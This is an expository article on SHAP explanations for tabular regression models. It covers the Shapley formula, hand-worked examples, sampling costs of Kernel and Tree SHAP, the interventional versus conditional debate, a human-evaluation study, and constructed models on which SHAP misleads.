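# What SHAP can and cannot say about a tabular regression model: attribution, row sampling and the reading of trends

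## How SHAP explains a regression model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a trained machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a flat, a patient or a day's trading in a shop, and each column is a feature. A regressor is a trained model that turns a row into a number, such as a price, a length of stay or a demand forecast. Suppose a regressor values one flat at 360,000 euros, and its average prediction for a set of other flats is 180,000 euros. SHAP divides the difference between these two values among the features, giving one amount to floor area, another to distance from the city centre, and so on. These amounts, called SHAP values, add up exactly to the difference.

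Analysts usually compute SHAP values for hundreds or thousands of flats, average them to rank the features, and plot them to see how the contributions vary with each feature. They can then easily confuse three questions: what the model does with its inputs, how precise the computed SHAP values are, and what is true of flats and the people who buy them. The standard computation uses feature values and the model's predictions, but not actual sale prices. Accurate SHAP values therefore directly describe what the model does, including any wrong patterns it has learnt.

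The rule for the split comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features behind a single prediction as the players and estimated their shares by sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six existing explanation methods share one additive form. They named the Shapley version SHAP, introduced new ways to estimate it, and released a Python package.

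### The Shapley formula

Take a regressor $f$ with $p$ features, and let $N$ be the full set of them. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$ whose values count as known while the other features count as absent. Its value, $v(S)$, is the prediction the model gives on average when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with blank columns, so something has to stand in for the absent features. The stand-ins come from background rows, which are rows of data that the analyst sets aside for this purpose:

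$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the row being explained and $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$ are the background rows. For each background row, interventional SHAP keeps the flat's own values for the features in $S$, copies the remaining values from the background row, and runs the model. It then averages the $m$ predictions. This method fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, whereas conditional SHAP fills in values that are likely given the known ones. The two can give different results when features are correlated.

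With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over the background rows. With everything known, $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$ itself. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of what $i$ adds to each coalition that lacks it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) write the sum out for three features in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. The weight is one third when $i$ comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth for each of the two features that can precede it when it comes second.

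The ordering picture also explains why the contributions sum to the right total. In any one ordering the successive changes lead from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$ without a gap, so they add up to the same total whatever the order, and so does their average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i = f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley's case for this formula was that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give four:

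- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total, as above.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each.

A boosted-tree regressor is a sum of many small decision trees, so linearity lets an algorithm compute SHAP values for each tree and add them up.

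Lundberg and Lee base their uniqueness theorem on a different set of properties: local accuracy (the sum rule again), missingness (an absent feature gets nothing) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its SHAP value does not fall. These three properties do not imply symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee claimed that they did. van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry added as an assumption. SHAP values are symmetric anyway, so the correction does not change any computed values.

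All these conditions concern only how to divide a given $v$. The analyst still has to choose which background rows to use and how to fill in absent features.

### One flat, four coalitions

An example with two features is small enough to do by hand. Let the regressor predict a flat's price, in thousands of euros, as

$$f(\text{area},\text{distance}) = 4\cdot\text{area} - 0.2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\text{distance}$$

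with area in square metres and distance from the centre in kilometres. A square metre is then worth 4,000 euros at the centre and 200 euros less for every kilometre out. The flat under explanation has 100 m² and lies 2 km from the centre. There are two background rows, which is far too few for real work: a flat of 60 m² at 10 km, and one of 80 m² at 5 km.

| Known features | Rows fed to the model (m², km) | Predictions | $v(S)$ |
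|---|---|---|---|
| none | (60, 10) and (80, 5) | 120 and 240 | 180 |
| area | (100, 10) and (100, 5) | 200 and 300 | 250 |
| distance | (60, 2) and (80, 2) | 216 and 288 | 252 |
| both | (100, 2) | 360 | 360 |

Area adds 250 − 180 = 70 when it comes first and 360 − 252 = 108 when it comes second. With two features, each order has weight one half, so the SHAP value of area is 89. Distance adds 252 − 180 = 72 when it comes first and 360 − 250 = 110 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 91. The two values sum to 180, which is the prediction (360) minus the average prediction (180).

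Area contributes more when it is added second because the model multiplies the two features together, so extra square metres raise the prediction more once the flat is known to be central. The formula splits this joint gain evenly between the two features instead of listing it separately.

SHAP values depend on the background rows as well as on the flat being explained. Herren and colleagues prove that SHAP values computed against several background rows are the average of the values computed against each row alone. In the example, area gets 112 and distance 128 against the distant 60 m² flat alone, and area gets 66 and distance 54 against the 80 m² flat alone. The averages are 89 for area and 91 for distance, the same as the values computed against both rows together. Distance has the larger value against the first row and area has the larger value against the second, although the model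 and the flat being explained are the same.

### Linear models

For a linear regressor the whole sum collapses into one product. Write the model as $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_j x_j$ and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ over the background rows. Under interventional SHAP, known features enter with their own values and absent ones with their means:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j$$

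Adding feature $i$ to any coalition replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_ix_i$ and leaves everything else alone. The change is therefore the same for every $S$, and since the weights in the Shapley formula sum to one,

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient $w_j$ times the feature's distance from its mean $\mu_j$. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary and credit the observation to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their printed version gives the constant term of the explanation as the intercept $b$, which is incorrect in general. The constant must be the average prediction, $b+\sum_j w_j\mu_j$, for the contributions to add up to the prediction. This equals $b$ only when the sum is zero, for instance after centring every feature.

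Suppose the coefficient of area is 3 thousand euros per square metre and the mean area is 70 m². A flat of 100 m² then gets a SHAP value of +90 thousand euros for its area, and a flat of 40 m² gets −90 thousand. The negative value means that the smaller flat's area pulls the prediction below what it would be at the mean area, not that area lowers the price, since the coefficient is positive for both flats. Measuring area in square feet would give the same SHAP values, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor by which the distance from the mean grows.

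### From single predictions to rankings and plots

To rank features, analysts pick a set of explained rows, the rows whose predictions they decompose, and average the size of the SHAP values over them. The global importance of feature $j$ over $n$ explained rows is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j^{(r)}\big|$$

In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value equals its absolute coefficient times the average distance of the explained rows from the background mean. A feature with a steep coefficient scores low if it hardly varies. If each metre of ceiling height adds 50,000 euros but ceilings are on average 5 cm from the mean, ceiling height scores 2,500 euros. Area, at 3,000 euros per square metre and an average distance of 20 m², scores 60,000 euros. The same model could rank the features differently for flats with more varied ceilings.

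Global importance is the mean absolute SHAP value, so it doesn't show whether the model predicts higher or lower prices for large flats. It also doesn't show how a feature's effect varies across predictions. A feature that shifts every prediction by 5 has the same global importance as one that shifts one prediction in twenty by 100 and has no effect on the rest. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a mortality model with 79 features and data from 14,407 people. They found that several medical measurements with low global importance had very large SHAP values for a few individuals.

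A beeswarm plot shows the sign and spread of each feature's SHAP values. Each feature has a horizontal strip, and each explained row is a dot in that strip, positioned by its SHAP value. Dots that would overlap are stacked, so the strip is thicker where many rows have similar SHAP values. The dots are usually coloured from blue for low values of the feature to red for high ones, and the strips are ordered by global importance. The plot does not show how features behave jointly, because nothing links a row's dot in one strip to its dot in the next. Colour gives only a rough idea of how the SHAP value varies with the feature's value.

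*Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial in the SciPy proceedings, concludes from such a plot that customers with higher balances are more likely to take out a term deposit. The plot, for a model of 45,211 contacts in a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, shows only that higher balances tend to go with positive contributions to this model's output. That is at best indirect evidence of how customers behave, which would have to be checked in the bank's records.

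A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot per explained row. For a linear model under interventional SHAP, the dots lie on a straight line whose slope is the coefficient and which crosses zero at the feature's background mean. In other models, the dots often scatter vertically because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Lundberg and colleagues show this for systolic blood pressure. Many people in the mortality data have a reading of 180 mmHg, but its contribution varies between them and is larger for the young than for the old.

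The plot leaves out the contributions of all the other features, so it can show a high SHAP value for a row whose prediction is below average. Suppose the earlier example included a second flat of 100 m², 12 km from the centre. Its area has a SHAP value of 59, against 89 for the central flat, so both dots are well above zero on the dependence plot for area. But the distant flat's prediction is only 160, below the average of 180, because distance contributes −79.

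### Why large datasets force sampling

The Shapley formula runs over every coalition, and $p$ features form $2^p$ of them: 256 for eight features, more than a billion for thirty. Each coalition needs a prediction for every background row, and the whole exercise starts again for every explained row. For an estimator that treats the model as a closed box, the number of predictions is therefore roughly

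$$\text{explained rows}\times\text{background rows}\times\text{coalitions}$$

In the implementation documented in Polo Club's *Class KernelSHAP*, the table of predictions for a single explained row also has as many entries as the number of coalitions times the number of background rows.

The California housing data, a common test case for regressors, is small by current standards, with 20,640 rows and 8 features. Explaining every row, with every row also used as background, still takes about 108 billion predictions, because each pair of explained and background rows needs one prediction for each of the 254 feature coalitions other than the empty and full ones. At a million predictions a second, that takes 30 hours. With 1,000 explained rows and 100 background rows, it takes 25 seconds.

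Lundberg and colleagues estimated how much processor time precise SHAP values would take on a wider table, a kidney-disease dataset with 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features. They required the standard deviation of the estimates across repeated runs to stay below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect. Closed-box methods would have needed almost two days, and more than three years for the values that separate out interactions between pairs of features. The comparison used a single background row, the mean of the data. A hundred background rows would have required a hundred times as many predictions.

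Analysts sample instead. They can sample background rows, explained rows and coalitions, and the resulting errors differ. Sampling coalitions adds noise to each SHAP value, which analysts can estimate by rerunning the calculation with another random seed. Sampling background rows changes $v$ for all explained rows at once. In a linear model, for example, an unrepresentative background moves $\mu_i$ and so shifts every SHAP value of feature $i$ by the same amount, and explaining more rows does not average this shift away. Sampling explained rows does not change any SHAP value and affects only which values enter the ranking or the plot.

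Which of these samples an analysis needs depends on the estimator. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model because it uses nothing but predictions. It evaluates $v(S)$ for a collection of coalitions, codes each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, and fits a weighted linear regression of $v(S)$ on those codes. A coalition with $s$ of the $p$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\,s\,(p-s)}$$

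With these weights, and with every coalition included, the regression coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which amounts to forcing the contributions to sum correctly. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With eight features, a coalition of one has twenty times the weight of a coalition of four. If the regression uses only a sample of the coalitions, its coefficients are estimates of the SHAP values. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes two techniques that current estimators share for getting better estimates from a limited sample. They evaluate each drawn coalition together with its complement, and they favour very small and very large coalitions.

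Much of this depends on the software's defaults. According to the documentation of the SHAP package, Kernel SHAP evaluates $2p+2048$ coalitions per explained row by default, which for thirty features is 2,108 out of about a billion possible ones. Since version 0.47, it also keeps only ten features per explanation by default. In a wide table, all other features get a value of zero for that row, which lowers their global importance. The R function *kernelshap* evaluates all coalitions for up to eight features and a sample of them for more.

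Background rows may be sampled too. In an example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, using 455 background rows triggers a warning about slow run times, with advice to sample the rows or replace them with a few cluster averages. According to ModelOriented's release notes, if the user supplies no background, the R function draws 200 random rows from the data being explained, provided that data has at least 50 rows.

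Tree SHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, works only for decision trees and sums of trees, including random forests and gradient boosting. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks the share of all coalitions that would reach each leaf, so it covers every coalition without sampling. It has two modes. The interventional mode needs background rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 of them. The path-dependent mode needs none, because it weights each branch by the number of training rows that went down it, a count already stored in the model. By default, the package uses the interventional mode if the user passes in background rows and the path-dependent mode otherwise, so leaving out that argument changes the definition of the SHAP values as well as the running time.

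| Estimator | Background rows | Explained rows | Sampled coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | needed | needed | needed, unless the features are few enough to list every coalition |
| Tree SHAP, interventional | needed | needed | none |
| Tree SHAP, path-dependent | none; uses training counts in the trees | needed | none |

Lundberg and colleagues say that Tree SHAP has no estimation variability. This is true when the model and background rows are fixed, so two runs on the same inputs give identical values. A different set of 200 background rows, the number they used in their experiments, could give different values.

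Sampling is now much less necessary for tree models. In the standard package, the running time of the interventional mode still grows with the product of the numbers of explained and background rows, but newer algorithms process the two sets separately, so their running time grows with the sum. Nadel and Wettenstein computed exact interventional values for 3 million rows against 5 million background rows, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor; the best earlier method took 44 minutes. Their method was less suited to deep trees because the preparatory work roughly tripled with each extra level. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced that growth to roughly a doubling and handled trees up to 21 levels deep on a machine with 50 GB of memory. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) instead reduces the time per explained row, and on 1,000 rows of census data it ran six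 times as fast as standard Tree SHAP for a large boosted ensemble. An analyst with a boosted-tree regressor can therefore often explain every row against a very large background. A neural network or a pipeline of mixed models still requires Kernel SHAP or one of its successors, and usually all three samples.

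## Correlated features: two definitions, two answers

Even exact SHAP values depend on how absent features are given values. Interventional SHAP assigns these values without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the known ones. If the features are independent, the known ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the two versions agree. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that they generally agree only in that case. Even a very simple model can show how much they differ when features are dependent.

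### A model that ignores one of its features

Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The data has two features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. The model does not use $x_2$ at all. The two versions of SHAP assign these values to the four coalitions:

| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
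| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $0$ | $r\,x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The two definitions differ only in the row for $x_2$ alone. Interventional SHAP averages $x_1$ over all background rows and gets its mean, 0. Conditional SHAP averages $x_1$ over cases with the given value of $x_2$, and for two standard normal features that average is $r\,x_2$.

Averaging what each feature adds over the two possible orders gives, for interventional SHAP,

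$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-0)=x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-r\,x_2)=x_1-\frac{r\,x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(r\,x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{r\,x_2}{2}$$

Both pairs sum to $x_1$, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. With a correlation of 0.8, three rows come out as follows:

| Row $(x_1,x_2)$ | Prediction | Interventional $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ | Conditional $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ |
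|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.8, 0.8 |

In the last row, the prediction equals the average, but conditional SHAP gives the two features sizeable attributions that cancel. Knowing that $x_2$ is 2 raises the expected prediction to 1.6, and also knowing the value of $x_1$ lowers it back to 0.

The two definitions also give different global importances. Over many rows, interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.80 and $x_2$ zero. Conditional SHAP gives them 0.58 and 0.32, so more than a third of the total goes to a feature that the model does not use. On real data, how much the top five features differ between the two definitions depends on the correlations in that data.

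Conditional SHAP also splits credit between correlated features that the model does use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with standard normal features. Interventional SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations are. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the steps above give conditional values of 1, $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5, although their coefficients are 2 and 3.

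### The case for interventional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was itself the right definition and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

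Their argument is causal, but the causes in question are the numbers fed into the model. These numbers determine the output, whatever causes what among the flats or patients they describe. To measure the effect of one input, an analyst should set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Setting an input leaves the others alone, whereas observing a high value of one feature changes what values to expect for the rest. In the notation of causal inference, the quantity of interest is therefore

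$$E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=E\big[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

Interventional SHAP estimates the average on the right-hand side from background rows. The calculation neither requires nor provides knowledge of real-world causes.

On this view, the credit for $x_2$ in the example is wrong, because a feature should get a nonzero SHAP value only if the model depends on it. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features that are always equal, only one of which the model uses. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives the unused feature 0.25, half of the total. This is consistent with the null player condition, which requires a zero value only for features that never change $v$. Under conditional SHAP, learning $x_2$ changes $v$, even though changing $x_2$ never changes $f$.

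Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, using simulated normal data and 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data. Interventional SHAP came closer than conditional SHAP to their target, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. But that target is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, so the tests measure how far conditional SHAP departs from the interventional answer and don't show which definition is better.

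A more practical argument for interventional SHAP is that it helps with debugging. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that it can reveal whether a model uses body mass index or weight, even though the two are correlated. Conditional SHAP would credit both.

Most software now uses interventional SHAP. It is the default for Kernel SHAP, according to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), and for recent releases of Tree SHAP, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). In Tree SHAP, it is the default only when the analyst supplies background rows.

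### The case for conditional SHAP

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on rows that could never occur. Researchers call such rows off-manifold, meaning they lie outside the region where real data is found. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic.

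The two-feature example produces such rows as well. With a correlation of 0.8, cases with $x_1=2$ have values of $x_2$ around 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Interventional SHAP may combine $x_1=2$ with a background value of −2 for $x_2$, which is six standard deviations below 1.6. This does no harm when the model ignores $x_2$. If the model uses both features, its prediction for this row enters the SHAP values even though no nearby training data constrained it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about physical systems, where fixed equations link the variables, so independently drawn values rarely form a possible state.

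A further argument concerns models that are identical on all real data. Zhao and colleagues take two features that record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1=2x_2$ in every row, and compare two models:

$$f_A=10x_1+x_2,\qquad f_B=x_1+19x_2$$

Both models equal $21x_2$ on every row that can occur. Suppose both features have mean zero. For the row (2, 1), interventional SHAP gives the features 20 and 1 under the first model, and 2 and 19 under the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 10.5 under both models. An analyst who wants to know what information the predictions rely on has good reason to prefer the conditional answer, since the difference between 20 and 2 reflects only which formula training happened to produce. But if the relationship between the two columns can break, for instance because one sensor fails, the difference matters a great deal because the models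 can then give different predictions.

Credit for unused features can also be useful. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. They included age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference but left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index considerable credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. Conditional SHAP could likewise show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers had removed. Simpler tools, such as a table of correlations, can also find features that stand in for the removed one.

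In the same experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation, and the other features became less important although the model had not changed. A weakness of conditional rankings is therefore that they depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. In the two-feature example, the attribution to $x_1$ is $x_1$ if the analyst drops the column for $x_2$, and $x_1-r\,x_2/2$ if the column stays.

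Supporters of conditional SHAP often describe it as "true to the data". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) objects that it is true to both the model and the data, because it combines the model's predictions with the correlations among its features. Like interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP uses no actual outcomes, so it reflects any wrong patterns in the model.

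### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither definition is right in general and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They support this with two experiments, one favoring each definition.

The first concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their means one after another, and recorded the fall in the predicted log odds of default. Rankings from interventional SHAP led to a much larger fall than rankings from conditional SHAP. They had to, because the log odds are linear in the features, and setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its interventional SHAP value. The experiment still shows that conditional SHAP can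 point an applicant to features that have little or no effect on the decision.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for genes that affect the response to cancer drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

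Conditional SHAP's advantage came partly from the choice of model. When the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, interventional SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP had on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Michiels and colleagues show that the same model and data can call for different explanations. In their first example, a court uses a model that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and ignores race, which is correlated with the record. The defendant should learn that the model does not use race, so interventional SHAP is the better choice. In their second, a hospital uses a model that predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. They argue that obesity should get some credit, because losing weight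 could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

A correlation between obesity and a high heart rate isn't enough to support the hospital argument, though. Conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit if the two merely shared a cause and losing weight had no effect on heart rate. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations would be a better basis, but point out that analysts seldom know them.

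They propose reporting both kinds of credit by splitting each conditional SHAP value into a part that comes from the model's use of the feature and a part that comes through correlated features. In the example $f=x_1$, all of the credit for $x_2$, $r\,x_2/2$, falls into the second part. A reader can then see both that the model does not use $x_2$ and how much information $x_2$ carries about the prediction.

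Other methods try to avoid the choice. One keeps interventional SHAP but excludes unrealistic rows. *RelShap* (2026) notes that this requires a classifier to identify the realistic rows, so the explanations may depend on the classifier's quality. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) splits a model into single-feature effects and interactions while accounting for correlation. This would assign $f=x_1$ entirely to $x_1$. The split is estimated from predictions on real rows only, but the theory assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges can occur. It therefore does not cover the impossible combinations that prompted the objection to interventional SHAP.

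### Errors in estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP is much harder to compute. An analyst who wants the average prediction for people exactly 5.879 feet tall may find only one such person in the data. The usual remedies are to average over similar rows, assume a distribution such as the normal, or train a surrogate model that reproduces the original predictions when some features are hidden. Each adds error, and that error is hard to measure on real data because the true conditional averages are unknown.

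Zhao and colleagues split the error into two parts. Write $\hat\phi_n$ for the SHAP value that a method estimates from $n$ rows, $\hat\phi_\infty$ for the value it would reach with unlimited data, and $\phi$ for the true conditional SHAP value:

$$\hat\phi_n-\phi=(\hat\phi_n-\hat\phi_\infty)+(\hat\phi_\infty-\phi)$$

They call the first part observation bias, which comes from having too few rows, and the second structural bias, which comes from wrong assumptions and doesn't go away with more rows. They class interventional SHAP as a method that wrongly assumes independence. For someone who wants to know how the model uses its inputs, its "structural bias" is just the difference between two definitions.

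They tested several methods on two datasets. Bike Sharing has 17,389 hourly records with 11 features, and a boosted-tree regressor predicted the number of rentals. Census Income has records of 48,842 adults, and a boosted-tree classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The researchers first measured how unrealistic the filled-in rows were. They trained a classifier to separate real rows from artificial ones, and it flagged as artificial 54% of the rows that interventional SHAP creates on Bike Sharing and 45% on Census Income. When absent features were filled in from a single fixed baseline instead, the shares rose to 67% and 76%. These shares depend on the cut-off the researchers chose, and a flagged row may be unusual rather than impossible.

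They then explained 100 predictions from each model. Bike Sharing includes both the temperature and the "feels like" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.99. Interventional SHAP and Tree SHAP gave much more importance to the first than to the second, while conditional SHAP, estimated with a surrogate model, gave them similar amounts. In the census data, working time appeared twice, in hours and in minutes per week. Interventional SHAP and Tree SHAP gave the minutes no importance. The surrogate gave importance to both columns, but unequally, even though they contain identical information.

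Path-dependent Tree SHAP gives zero attribution to any feature that the trees never split on, although researchers often class it as an approximation to conditional SHAP. It would therefore also give $x_2$ zero in the example $f=x_1$.

The surrogate needed far more data than interventional SHAP, whose estimates settled at about 1,000 rows. On Census Income, the surrogate's observation bias was still much higher than that of the other methods at 10,000 rows. The researchers also added a column of pure noise, drawing about one value in a thousand from a distribution centred on 10 and the rest from one centred on 0. Conditional SHAP gave the noise high importance on rows with the rare values, even though the surrogate had trained on the whole training set. An analyst could easily mistake this for the legitimate credit that conditional SHAP gives to unused but correlated features.

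Software for conditional SHAP has improved since then, but uncertainty is still hard to report. The R package *shapr* offers many ways to estimate conditional SHAP values, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, it does not provide confidence intervals that are proven to be reliable for the resulting importances.

### Eight versions in front of human analysts

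Most of this debate concerns mathematical properties. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) tested whether the choice of version affects the people who read the explanations. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud, and each dataset had a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model.

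Participants saw the model's risk score and the feature values for every case. Most cases also came with an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short written reasons. The version of SHAP varied at random without participants' knowledge. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated any explanation as clear or confusing. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means higher odds. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases that had no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

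| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Feature means | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws over a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Jointly from background rows (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values likely given the known features (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
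| Values from a similar case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. But the estimates are imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or harm. Accuracy depended far more on the model, and participants were much less likely to decide correctly when its score was wrong.

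Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% without any detectable gain in accuracy, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model too much. Interventional SHAP raised the odds by 11%, which is within one standard error of no effect. Participants found explanations clearest when each absent feature was drawn separately. This method ignores all correlations, so it creates even more unrealistic rows than interventional SHAP does.

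Approximation error may have influenced how participants responded to conditional and interventional SHAP, which complicates the comparison in the table. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version. The network for interventional SHAP identified the same top feature as a careful Kernel SHAP calculation in 80% of cases, but the one for conditional SHAP did so in only 63%. All the tasks were also yes-or-no decisions, so the results may not apply to people who use SHAP to understand a predicted price or demand forecast.

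## Regression models built to make SHAP mislead

SHAP values can mislead even when the features are independent, so that interventional and conditional SHAP agree. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have built models to demonstrate this. Their first examples were classifiers. One could object that class labels are not really numbers and that averaging them makes little sense. A regressor from *The Explanation Game* by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) avoids that problem.

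### A feature that fixes the prediction but gets zero

The regressor has two independent features. Each takes values between −0.5 and 1.5, all equally likely. The model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0.5\\ x_2-2 & \text{if } x_1<0.5 \text{ and } x_2<0.5\\ x_2+1 & \text{if } x_1<0.5 \text{ and } x_2\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The row to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. When $x_1$ is 1, the prediction is 1 for every value of $x_2$.

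| Known features | Predictions that enter the average | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | half the rows average 1, a quarter average −2, a quarter average 2 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | always 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | half the rows average 1, the other half give 2 | 1.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

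Although $x_1$ alone determines the prediction, its SHAP value is zero, and $x_2$ gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. The value for $x_1$ is zero because learning $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction by 0.5, learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected prediction by 0.5, and SHAP averages the two changes.

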